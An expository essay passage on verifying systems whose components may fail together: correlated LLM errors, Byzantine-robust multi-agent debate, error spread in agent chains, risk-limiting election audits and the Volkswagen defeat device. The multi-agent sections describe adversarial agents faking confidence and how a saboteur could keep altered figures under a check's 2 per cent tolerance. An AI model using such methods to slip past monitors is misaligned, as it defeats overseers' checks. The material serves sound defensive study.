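The students had made some of the same mistakes without copying. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line with the reference point in the middle. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found were in two or more programs, and in their early analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. They remark that for the system's reliability, "it does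 not matter why programs fail on the same input".

Voting would still have helped. According to their published counts, a program failed on about 700 of the million tests on average. In a group of three programs chosen at random from the 27, two or more would have failed together on about 37 tests. That is roughly a nineteenfold improvement, though if failures had been independent, there would have been only about one such test. A vote among all 27 would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed at once. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes later work in which Hatton reached a similar conclusion, that voting may bring useful gains even when failures are not independent.

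Some of these coincidences may have been harmless, because Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong, and 240 of those were intermediate results leading up to the decision whether to launch. They caution that they tested only one application. Supporters of N-version programming replied that failures can be independent if teams follow a stricter development process.

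For systems where a failure could kill people, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments cannot justify assuming that the computers fail independently, because the required reliability is too high to test. They add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. If a system fails once in a billion runs, for example, a million tests would usually reveal no failures.

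Knight and Leveson tested with random inputs, so the 37 failures in a million estimate only how often a vote of three programs will fail by accident. A saboteur who can choose the inputs needs to find only one that makes the vote fail, and can then reuse it.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies can now put the same question to models from several developers, which looks like a cheap form of N-version programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another.

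On the first leaderboard this happened about 60 per cent of the time, when random choices among the wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. On the second it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Some agreement is expected, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. But models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so replacing every voter with a better model may make the group less diverse.

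Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Without more information, an auditor could not tell whether the cause was a shared origin, similar training data or something else. Ordinary pairs of models agree on wrong answers so often that agreement alone is poor evidence of collusion or tampering.

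*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but counting votes could not reveal which one. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify that model.

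AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated, which limits how much averaging their forecasts helps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three forecasters' errors are equally large, average out to zero and have correlation ρ, then averaging the forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + 2ρ)/3. This removes two-thirds of the squared error for independent forecasters, about half for people with a correlation of 0.2, and about 15 per cent for these three models. Averaging more models with the same correlation could never remove more than 23 per cent.

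Shared errors also weaken an audit in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The judge's opinion is therefore not an independent check, even if a different company built the judge. A company also cannot establish that AI-written programs fail independently by checking that they look different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that neither the correctness nor the diversity of such programs shows whether they fail on the same inputs.

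### Agents that score each other's answers

Besides voting, agents can read each other's answers and revise their own, which gives a bad answer more chances to spread. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tried to limit this spread without first working out which agents were malicious.

Lee and colleagues call an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information to the others. A *faulty* Byzantine agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of limited ability or internal errors. An *adversarial* one does not follow the protocol, and may, for example, send different answers to different agents. Reliable agents can't tell the two apart, so the same filter has to handle both. Lee and colleagues still distinguish the two in their goals, because they want the protocol to help faulty agents, which may improve after reading better answers.

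Their protocol works as follows:

1. Every agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. Every agent sends its answer to its neighbours in the network, and scores each answer that it receives.
3. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards the lowest of them, up to a fixed number F.
4. It reconsiders its answer in the light of the ones that remain, and may keep its original answer.

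The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for six rounds. With seven agents, this takes 91 calls to a language model for each question.

In the main test, four strong agents ran on GPT-4o mini and two weak ones on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The seventh agent, an adversary, sent wrong answers from a weak model and always reported full confidence in them. Lee and colleagues gave the group 100 fairly hard problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, under three network layouts. They compared their protocol with an earlier one, CP-WBFT, in which agents rely on the confidence the others report.

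| Result on MATH, across three networks | Agents rely on reported confidence | Agents score the answers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of strong agents, before and after | 79–81%, then 41–50% | 77–81%, then 77–80% |
| Accuracy of weak agents, before and after | 23–25%, then 42–58% | 22–26%, then 26–38% |
| Change in average accuracy of all seven | −8.7 to −17.5 points | +0.4 to +3.0 points |
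| Problems on which the majority of the six honest agents was right | 38–49% | 78–79% |

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) introduced CP-WBFT and reported exceptional performance under extreme Byzantine conditions. Lee and colleagues argue that the method implicitly assumes that Byzantine agents report their confidence honestly. An adversary would violate this assumption, though an agent making an honest mistake might not. When each agent scores the answers itself, an adversary no longer controls the score that determines whether its answer counts.

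With the proposed protocol, the final majority was about as accurate as a single strong agent had been at the start, and nobody had to know which agents were strong. In a harder test, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversarial ones. The four had solved every problem alone. After the discussion, they solved 93 per cent with the proposed protocol and 10 per cent with reported confidence, so even the better protocol made them somewhat less accurate.

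Lee and colleagues also kept four strong agents and replaced the two weak ones with adversaries one at a time. The accuracy of the honest majority stayed between 83 and 97 per cent and didn't fall steadily as the number of adversaries rose. This is direct evidence that the filter can treat mistaken and adversarial agents alike, but it comes from only 30 problems, and the adversaries simply repeated a weak model's wrong answers with exaggerated confidence. Lee and colleagues did not test a more capable adversary, which would look for wrong answers that the other agents would score highly.

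The proof by Lee and colleagues doesn't rule out attacks that use persuasive wrong answers. They set F, the number of faulty agents, at 3, although seven machines can tolerate only two Byzantine faults under the 3f + 1 rule. They can exceed that limit because they prove something weaker than agreement on the right answer. A reliable agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as highly as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. If the agent judges answers badly, a persuasive wrong answer may pass. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the agents' ability to score, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong.

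### Agents whose answers vary from run to run

The classical proofs assume that working machines follow their instructions exactly and give the same output for the same input. Language models don't reliably do either. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that classical protocols require values to match byte for byte. If one model reported "4,120 units" and another "just over four thousand", these protocols would treat the answers as a disagreement. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that an agent can reason differently from the others and still be correct, so an auditor who treats every disagreement as a Byzantine fault will raise false alarms.

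Experiments suggest that AI agents can have serious trouble reaching agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents running on two small Qwen models exchanged messages to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer one number over another. A single Byzantine agent made agreement collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups could fail to agree even when the number of faulty agents was well within the limit set by the 3f + 1 rule.

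The theorem says that a suitable procedure exists and that machines following it will succeed. A language model told to reach agreement may follow some other procedure, so these failures don't contradict the theorem. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* therefore added classical filters to the agents. In the simplest filters, ordinary software discards the f highest and f lowest numbers that an agent receives and averages the rest. If four agents report 4,118, 4,120, 4,120 and 9,000, and at most one is faulty (f = 1), the filter drops 4,118 and 9,000 and returns 4,120. Every remaining number lies within the range of the honest reports, whatever the faulty agent sent. The filters restored agreement when every agent could talk to every other, and improved it on sparser networks that met the theory's conditions.

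This partly answers the objection, because the guarantee can apply to the software around the agents even if it can't apply to the agents themselves. But the filter needs numbers it can sort, so somebody has to score an essay or a program first, and the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of those scores.

### Errors that spread along a chain

Voting doesn't help if all the voters start from the same wrong figure, and in many AI systems the agents don't vote but pass their work from one to the next. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these numbers into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency without seeing the filings.

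In one example, a company's costs were $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent increase from that figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the well-argued report. None of the agents is malicious, and the last three follow their instructions.

To measure how far such errors travel, Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's work on 140 questions. GPT-4o, checking without access to the filings, flagged 72.0 per cent of the errors at the first stage and 50.9 per cent in the final report. A simple program that compared numbers with the reference data caught 91.9 per cent at first and 67.1 per cent at the end. Every error was detectable by at least one method at some stage, but both methods missed 23.7 per cent in the final report. By then, a percentage or a general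 statement about rising costs might have replaced the original figure.

In a second experiment, they ran the same kind of number check either after each of the first three agents or once at the end. The wrong numbers survived in 60.7 per cent of cases with no check, 58.4 per cent with a check at the end and 16.2 per cent with checks along the way. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking early, because the check at the end could flag an error but no agent remained to correct it. A company that refused to publish flagged reports would benefit more from a final check than these figures suggest. Only one of the 266 interventions along the way rejected a correct number.

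The inserted errors were random, so the experiment is better evidence about accidents than about sabotage. Most of the wrong amounts differed from the true ones by 15 to 40 per cent, and the checks along the way ignored differences of up to 2 per cent. A saboteur who knew about this tolerance could change every figure by 1.9 per cent without triggering any of the checks.

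## Elections: checking the outcome without trusting the software

The reviewer in that chain approved a wrong figure because it had no access to the company's filings. Election auditors can check the source if voters mark paper ballots, because people can recount them without the machines. Auditors can then treat the scanners and their software like any other component, with the ballots as the independent record.

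Early touchscreen voting machines left no such record. They stored and counted votes only in software, so a software fault could change the outcome without leaving a trace. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, mention a system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Rivest and Wack doubt that testing the machines on election day would have revealed the problem.

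### Software independence

Rivest and Wack call a voting system software independent if a flaw or alteration that nobody has noticed in its software can never make the result wrong without leaving some way to find out. The definition treats an attacker's change and a programmer's error alike.

Rivest's maxim in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (2008) is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". To apply the definition of software independence, he imagines an adversary who can secretly replace all the software in the voting system. If the adversary could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system is software dependent. Rivest notes that the adversary need not be a person and can stand for the limits of software development and testing. The adversary's program could do anything that a bug missed by every test could do, so a system that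 is safe from the adversary is also safe from the bug.

Detecting a wrong outcome is of limited use if officials can only fix it by holding the election again. Rivest and Wack therefore define *strong* software independence, which also requires that officials can correct the outcome without a new vote. A touchscreen machine that prints each vote for the voter to check meets the basic definition, but it meets the strong one only if the law lets officials use the printed votes as the official ballots.

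The idea became part of the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines in February 2021, expanded to cover hardware as well as software. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) then tried to state the definition mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence* and found that it left several things unspecified.

A software-independent voting system can still require voters to trust people and other software. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, a scanner counts paper ballots, and a trusted official counts them again in private and raises an alarm if the totals differ. The system is software independent because the official's count will expose any wrong total from the scanner. But the official could announce a false result and nobody would know. The definition of software independence covers only changes to the software that records, counts and reports votes. It assumes that everyone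 and everything else works properly, including the software that determines who may vote.

The original wording also requires that auditors *can* detect a wrong outcome, without specifying how likely they are to do so. Suppose auditors compare one random ballot with the scanner's image of it. If an attacker has altered 2 per cent of the images, the auditors have a 2 per cent chance of noticing, yet the system meets the definition because detection is possible. Rivest had remarked that detection should be sufficiently likely but did not include this in the definition. What auditors can detect also depends on which checks the law allows and the county can afford.

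The definition also doesn't cover false alarms. A system that rejects every result would satisfy its literal wording, because such a system never misses a wrong result.

Jamroga and colleagues describe an election as a game between an auditor and an attacker, who represents all threats, whatever their cause. The attacker knows the auditor's method but not its random choices. ε is the greatest chance that the auditor rejects a correct outcome, and δ is the greatest chance that the auditor accepts a wrong one. If the auditor ignored the evidence and tossed a coin, ε and δ would add up to 1, so a useful audit must have a lower total. If the paper records are trustworthy, counting them all by hand makes both numbers zero. A risk-limiting audit keeps ε at zero and lets officials choose δ in advance, usually with much less work.

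### A risk-limiting audit

*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) defines a risk-limiting audit as a procedure that has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome and never changes a right one. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will leave a wrong outcome uncorrected. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) introduced the simplest method, which is also the one officials have tried most widely.

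Suppose that officials report that Alice beat Bob by 55 per cent to 45, and that the risk limit is 5 per cent. The audit goes as follows:

1. Officials publish the result and secure the paper ballots.
2. They roll a ten-sided die 20 times in public, as Colorado does. The digits go into a program that picks ballots at random, and anyone can run the program to check its picks.
3. Auditors find the first ballot and read it by eye. A running score starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 if the vote is for Alice and by 0.9 if it is for Bob, and leave it alone if the ballot is for neither.
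4. They continue with the next ballot until the score reaches 20, at which point Alice's win stands.
5. If the score does not reach 20, they eventually count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

The multipliers come from comparing the reported result with a tie. A sampled ballot is 1.1 times as likely to be for Alice if she has 55 per cent of the votes as if she has 50, and 0.9 times as likely to be for Bob. The score therefore measures how much better the reported result explains the sample than a tie does. The threshold of 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit.

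Thirty-two votes for Alice in a row would stop the audit, but it usually takes many more ballots. After 100 ballots that split 55 to 45, the score is 1.65. After 600 that split 330 to 270, it is 20.2. If those 600 had split evenly, the score would have fallen to 0.05.

*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the average number of ballots auditors must examine when the reported result is right, 2 ln(1/α)/m², where α is the risk limit and m is the winner's margin. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the average is about 600 ballots for a margin of 10 points, 2,400 for 5 points and 60,000 for 1 point. At a 1-point margin, a small county may as well count every ballot. Auditors who want a 90 per cent chance of finishing with their first sample need roughly two to four times the average.

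The number of ballots an audit must check depends much more on the margin than on the size of the electorate. In simulations by Ottoboni and colleagues, an audit of a contest with a 10-point margin needed about 2,000 ballots to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing, whether 100,000 people voted or 10 million. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the average sample size for each of 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

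With more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate score for the winner against each loser. In an example from *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019), three candidates have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the vote, and the audit examines an average of 123 ballots. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) extends the mathematics from single contests to majorities in a parliament.

Colorado began routine statewide audits of this kind in 2017. In January 2020, Stark listed four states whose laws required them (Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia) and two whose laws authorised them (California and Washington). By then, officials had run pilots in 11 states and in Denmark. Michigan ran a statewide pilot after the November 2020 election.

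### Why the cause of a miscount makes no difference

Suppose the report is wrong and Alice and Bob tied. The next ballot for either of them is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so on average it multiplies the score by 1. If Bob actually won, the average is below 1.

*Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2024) compares the score to the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1, cannot go into debt, and plays games that are fair or worse. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If 1,000 such gamblers each stop on reaching $20, they can expect to hold at most $1,000 between them, because no game favours them. That is enough for only 50 of them to have $20. Likewise, a wrong outcome has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the audit.

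This argument depends only on what is on the paper ballots and how the auditors choose them. The limit would be the same whether a dirty scanner lens, a wrong setting or a hacker produced the false 55 per cent. Lindeman and colleagues promise in their abstract to correct wrong outcomes "regardless of why the outcomes are incorrect".

An attacker who can choose the false result still cannot raise its chance of passing the audit above 1 in 20. If the software reported 90 per cent for Alice, the multipliers would be 1.8 and 0.2, which still average 1 in a tie. Six votes for Alice at the start would end that audit, but in a tie this happens only once in 64 times. The 1 in 20 limit applies to the combined chance of all the sequences that would end the audit.

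Errors that do not change the winner do not stop the audit either. Jamroga and colleagues note that scanners seldom count hand-marked ballots perfectly. An auditor who had to explain every misread ballot would rarely finish, but with this method the auditor only has to establish that Alice got more votes than Bob.

### What the guarantee needs

The paper record has to be trustworthy, which for Stark means that a full hand count of it would show the true winners. If someone has removed a box of ballots, the audit still limits the risk from counting errors, but not the risk that the wrong candidate takes office.

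Officials therefore have to check the paper as well as the count. In one procedure that Jamroga and colleagues describe, officials compare the seal on each ballot box with a photograph taken at the polling place. If somebody has disturbed the seal, they interview everyone who had the box, examine every ballot for signs of forgery, and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. These checks are meant to find out whether the record is complete, even though they resemble a criminal investigation. A box lost by accident leaves the same gap as a stolen one. Whatever the cause of a gap, Stark's software assumes that each missing ballot had the votes most damaging to the reported winner.

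The auditors must also draw the sample after officials have committed to the totals and the order of the ballots, for the same reason that the random list in Freivalds' check must stay unknown until the product is final. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that someone who knew the draw in advance might arrange the stacks so that the audit picked ballots supporting a false outcome. Someone who knew the sample before the totals came out could also report percentages that fit it. The multipliers would then depend on the sample, so the argument about fair games would no longer apply.

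In a comparison audit, auditors compare paper ballots with the machines' records of them. Stark (2022) describes this method as more efficient than polling ballots. Here too, the sample must stay unknown until the records are final.

This requirement can conflict with the need to protect the paper. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest drawing the sample in polling places on election night, before anyone has had much chance to lose or replace ballots. But the county reports its totals after the draw, so whoever produces the totals must not see the sample. Ottoboni and colleagues mention a version of the test that would avoid this problem because it does not use the reported totals. Observers also need to be present, because there is no obvious way to prove afterwards that the auditors examined the ballots the program picked.

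### When a machine marks the ballot

A paper ballot is harder to trust if a computer has filled it in. A ballot-marking device lets voters choose candidates on a screen, then prints a ballot with their choices. In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (2020), Appel, DeMillo and Stark argue that voters can make mistakes with a pen or a screen, but bugs and hackers can alter votes only when a device marks the ballot. Only the voter knows what the printout should show, so every check of the device depends on voters reading their printouts.

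Suppose a device switches votes from Alice to Bob on 1,000 of 100,000 ballots, and one in ten affected voters notices. Those 100 voters complain and get a fresh ballot. The other 900 wrong ballots go into the box, reducing Alice's margin by 1,800 votes, and a perfect hand count will still record them as votes for Bob.

When officials see one complaint for every thousand voters, they cannot tell, as Stark points out, whether the voters touched the wrong name or the devices printed the wrong one. Nor can they rule out that some voters are lying to discredit the election. Holding a new election whenever enough people complained would let a dishonest group overturn a correct outcome, but doing nothing could let a wrong one stand. Officials need to distinguish bugs and attacks from voters' mistakes and lies. Distinguishing a bug from an attack would not help them much here, since both leave the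 same wrong ballots.

Appel and colleagues name two properties that a voting system needs for audits to confirm outcomes. A system is *contestable* if it can produce public evidence that a wrong outcome is untrustworthy, and *defensible* if it can produce public evidence that a right outcome is right. They found in 2020 that no federally certified ballot-marking device had either property. *BMDs are not meaningfully auditable*, a summary on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), says that hand-marked ballots counted by a scanner have both.

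Testing the devices is not a reliable substitute. Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, argue that voters can interact with a device in too many ways for auditors to test enough of them. They also conclude that watching for a rise in the number of printouts voters reject cannot reliably reveal problems large enough to change an outcome.

Others have replied that voters can check a printout accurately if they try. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum, Byrne and colleagues altered votes on printed ballots and required people to compare each ballot with the list of candidates they had used to vote. Participants made only four errors in 1,440 contests, regardless of the ballot's length or the position of the altered votes. The full title of *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) states that voters mostly can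 check their ballots but mostly don't. Stark cites experiments in which people rarely noticed errors even after spoken and written instructions to look. These findings are compatible because Kortum and colleagues made checking compulsory and gave people a list to check against. Kortum and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for ways to get voters to check.

Better checking by voters would weaken the objection considerably. If 95 per cent of the affected voters in the example noticed the error and corrected it, only 50 wrong ballots would remain, too few to matter except in a very close race. Officials would also have 950 complaints, which would be harder to dismiss as voters' mistakes.

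The remaining disagreement is about what counts as detection. Rivest classes ballot-marking devices as software independent because he assumes that enough voters will check their ballots. He does not require voters to be able to prove what they saw, whereas Appel and colleagues require public evidence. The devices also serve a purpose that pens cannot, and Rivest and Wack see great promise in them for disabled voters. But a blind voter may need software to read the ballot back, in which case the system may not be software independent for that voter.

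### Antrim County, Michigan

In the early hours of 4 November 2020, Antrim County published presidential results that put Joe Biden well ahead of Donald Trump. They were badly wrong, and the county issued corrections over the next three weeks. Halderman (2022), in *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident*, gives the totals:

| Published | Biden | Trump | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,769 | 4,509 | Scanners and the central computer used different versions of the ballot data |
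| 5 November | 7,289 | 9,783 | Staff had entered totals by hand but had not removed all the bad data |
| 6 November | 5,960 | 9,748 | Nothing in the presidential totals, but errors remained in other contests |

The trouble began in October, when the county corrected three ballot designs and loaded new data into its central computer. Staff should also have updated the memory cards in all 18 scanners, but 16 scanners still used the old data on election day.

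The system identifies each choice on each ballot by a number, and the numbers run in sequence through the county's townships in alphabetical order. One correction added a blank line for a write-in candidate to a school board contest in Central Lake. That added one to the number of every later choice on the same ballot and every choice in the townships that followed. When the central computer read a card with the old numbers, it credited votes for the second candidate in an affected contest to the first, and dropped votes for the first without warning.

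The county received reports of errors at about 8:15 that morning. Staff compared the results with the paper tapes the scanners had printed after the polls closed, found that they disagreed, and took the results down. A later hand count of the county's paper ballots confirmed the certified presidential result.

Neither step required anyone to know why the first count was wrong. A risk-limiting audit of that count would also have led to a hand count. With the reported vote shares, each vote for Biden would have multiplied the score by about 1.27 and each vote for Trump by about 0.73. A typical sample of 100 ballots would have brought the score below 0.0001.

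The hand count could not show whether someone had caused the error on purpose. A court had allowed a firm, Allied Security Operations Group, to examine the county's equipment, and the firm claimed that the voting system's maker had "intentionally and purposefully" built errors into the system to create fraud. President Trump repeatedly cited the firm's report. Michigan's Secretary of State and Attorney General asked Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, to investigate. His first report, *Analysis of the Antrim County, Michigan November 2020 Election Incident*, is dated 26 March 2021.

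Establishing the cause took much more work than counting the paper ballots. Halderman examined copies of the data from the central computer and all 18 memory cards, worked out how the software numbered the choices, and reconstructed election night from the logs. The data on every card matched either the old or the new version, a sign that nobody had altered it in some other way. He reproduced the main errors exactly from the mismatch between the two versions. He concluded that there had been no security breach and no credible evidence of a deliberate cause.

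Someone could in theory have left the cards unchanged on purpose, and the totals would have been the same. But this would have been a poor way to steal an election, because the scanners' tapes did not match the result and officials are supposed to compare the two before certifying it. An error chosen to escape that check would have looked different.

Knowing the cause was useful even though nobody had acted maliciously. Halderman found that the software did not check whether the cards and the central computer used the same data. Its only warning to people regenerating the files was that the old ones would be "unusable". A hand count would not have revealed this weakness, which could affect other counties that change their ballots late. While tracing the discrepancies, he found errors that remained in the final results of local contests. One of these errors, a single vote, may have changed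 the outcome of a village ballot question on whether to allow a marijuana shop.

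## Car emissions: a device that behaved differently when tested

Unlike a recount of paper ballots, which examines the same ballots that decide the election, an emissions test covers about half an hour of driving in a laboratory. Regulators then rely on the result for every car of that model, on every road, for years. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected when a diesel car was being tested and turned on the full emission controls only then. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and breathing problems.

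The EPA's first notice of violation, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars, as *Scientific American* reported in *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The EPA later raised the US total to about 590,000, including cars with larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. A news report in the CIMPLE database puts the total for the whole Volkswagen group at 11 million vehicles.

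### The 2014 road study

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the small study that led to the discovery. Reuters reported in *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests* that the ICCT expected American diesels to be cleaner than those sold elsewhere because they had to meet tougher standards. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, says that the award for the study was about $69,000 and that serendipity played a major role.

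For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University rented two diesel cars, got a third from a private owner, and checked that none had stored a fault code. They fitted each car with portable equipment that analysed its exhaust as it moved, and drove it over five routes in California. One was a motorway, three ran through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and the fifth climbed about 1,000 metres into the hills and came back. The Los Angeles city route closely followed the streets that engineers had used to develop the original US laboratory test. The team also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

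Two of the cars also went through the standard test, in which a car drives on rollers, at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. The US limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The study did not name the makes, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

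| Car | NOx control | Laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores NOx | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | Not part of the laboratory comparison | Within the limit, except about 10 times in the hills |

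Several innocent explanations fit the results poorly. The team checked the portable equipment's accuracy against the laboratory's own instruments. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the laboratory test began with a cold engine, so this should have made the road results lower by comparison. On the road, the Volkswagens carried 150 to 180 kilograms more than the laboratory test assumed, but this added only about a tenth to their weight of about 1,700 kilograms. Car A emitted 19 to 97 per cent more while it was burning soot out of its particle filter, and Thompson and colleagues suggested that this had stopped the NOx trap from clearing itself. But on the motorway, the car emitted more than nine times the limit even when it was not cleaning the filter.

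Car B averaged about six times the limit on the Seattle trip but stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on, so the equipment was not simply broken.

The measurements still could not show why the cars polluted so much. Thompson and colleagues did not allege cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. They also cited European research in which diesels exceeded their limits on the road by an average of four to seven times, so cars without cheating software could also exceed the limits by a large margin. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the software in September 2015, sixteen months after the date on the report.

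### Repairing the test

The laboratory had correctly measured the car's output during the test, but people breathed the exhaust that the same car produced in traffic. The excess NOx was a selected error, because Volkswagen's software confined it to conditions that the test did not cover. Better instruments or a stricter laboratory limit would not have exposed it.

Even before the scandal, European officials were looking for a test that better represented ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues report that a working group set up by the European Commission favoured two options. One was to keep the test in the laboratory but generate the driving pattern at random. A manufacturer cannot tune a car to a pattern that doesn't exist yet, and the random list in Freivalds' check has the same advantage. The other option was to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. ICCT (2014) used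 data from members of this group to analyse 15 diesel cars over 97 trips.

The EU added a road test, the real-driving emissions test, to the laboratory one. Since September 2017, new models have had to meet a NOx limit on the road, initially set at 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly to allow for measurement error. An official who finds too much NOx can refuse approval without establishing whether the cause is a cheating program, a cautious engineer or a poor catalyst. ICCT (2020) similarly argues for collecting more data from cars in use, which could reveal tampering by owners, defects manufacturers have not reported, and defeat devices regulators have not identified.

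A road test can also be unrepresentative. Officials who drove only on flat motorways at a steady speed might have passed car B, and they would have missed the hills where car C exceeded the limit. The time of day matters too, because rush-hour traffic cut the average speed on the team's motorway route from 78 to 42 kilometres an hour. Officials therefore need to vary the routes and conditions. Taking cars from rental firms and owners, as the West Virginia team did, also helps because the manufacturer cannot prepare them.

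### Banning defeat devices

The other fix is to ban the device itself. EU and US law had both banned "defeat devices" long before 2015. Whether a ban requires proof of intent depends on how the law defines the device.

The EU defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emission control system. The element must also reduce the system's effectiveness in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". The Court of Justice of the EU quotes this definition in *GSMB Invest* (2022).

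US law reaches nearly the same result through two definitions. *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines a defeat device for heavy vehicles as an auxiliary emission control device that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in normal use. It separately defines the auxiliary device as a design element that senses a parameter "for the purpose of" adjusting emission controls. The passenger-car rules use the same key words.

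Both definitions refer to the purpose of adjusting the emission controls, and neither requires an intent to deceive a regulator. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms for faults, a defeat device has to be deliberate but need not be malicious. A worn catalyst can release as much NOx as a defeat device, but it isn't one because nobody designed it to sense anything.

The exceptions could make motive relevant again. The EU permits a defeat device if the manufacturer needs it to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the vehicle safe, if the device works only while the engine is starting, or if the official test substantially covers the conditions in which the device operates. A manufacturer might say, perhaps sincerely, that it had weakened the emissions controls to protect the engine.

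The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this argument on 17 December 2020, in case C-693/18. A French court had asked about an unnamed manufacturer, widely understood to be Volkswagen, whose cars recirculated part of their exhaust through the engine to reduce NOx. An expert found that the software detected the approval test and opened the recirculation valve wider during it. If the valve had worked the same way on the road, the cars would have produced much less NOx but needed more frequent and expensive maintenance, according to the court's press release (reprinted in the *Debrecen Sun* as *A manufacturer cannot install a defeat device*).

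The court ruled that this was a defeat device, even if the controls occasionally worked just as well in ordinary driving. It limited the exception for engine protection to sudden and exceptional damage that creates an immediate hazard while someone is driving. Preventing the engine from ageing or clogging did not qualify, so a sincere wish to make engines last longer would not have been a defence. The court repeated these answers in *CLCV and Others* (2021).

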